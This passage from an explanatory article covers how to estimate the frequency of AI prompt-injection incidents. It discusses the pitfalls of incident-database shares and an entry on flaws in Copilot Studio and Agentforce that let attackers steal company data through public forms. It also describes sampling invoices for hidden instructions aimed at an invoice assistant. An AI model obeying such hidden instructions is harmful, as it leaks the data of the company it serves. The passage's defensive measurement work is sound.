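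Ranking the categories doesn't solve this, because each category's share depends on the others. Suppose 300 of the 6,639 classified records, or 4.5 percent, concerned prompt injection. If the database then gained 3,000 reports of misinformation, that share would fall to 3.1 percent, even though the number of prompt injection incidents hadn't changed.

Incident databases may also count a demonstration as harm. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, concerns flaws that Capsule Security found in Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce. The flaws let attackers steal company data through public forms. The monitor's explanation classifies the finding as direct harm and states that the flaws "were exploited in practice", but the entry's summary describes a security firm discovering the flaws, followed by repairs. Loss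 estimates based on such data should separate tests from attacks on real victims.

The company that owns the invoice assistant can get better numbers than any public database provides, because it knows how many invoices it receives. If it processes 2,000 a month, a clerk could check both the displayed page and the extracted text of a random 300 for hidden or suspicious instructions. If the clerk finds none, by the 3/*n* rule probably fewer than about 1 percent of that month's invoices contain instructions the check would detect. That could still mean almost 20 hostile invoices a month, so the company should also search the assistant's tool calls and outgoing requests for signs that one has worked.
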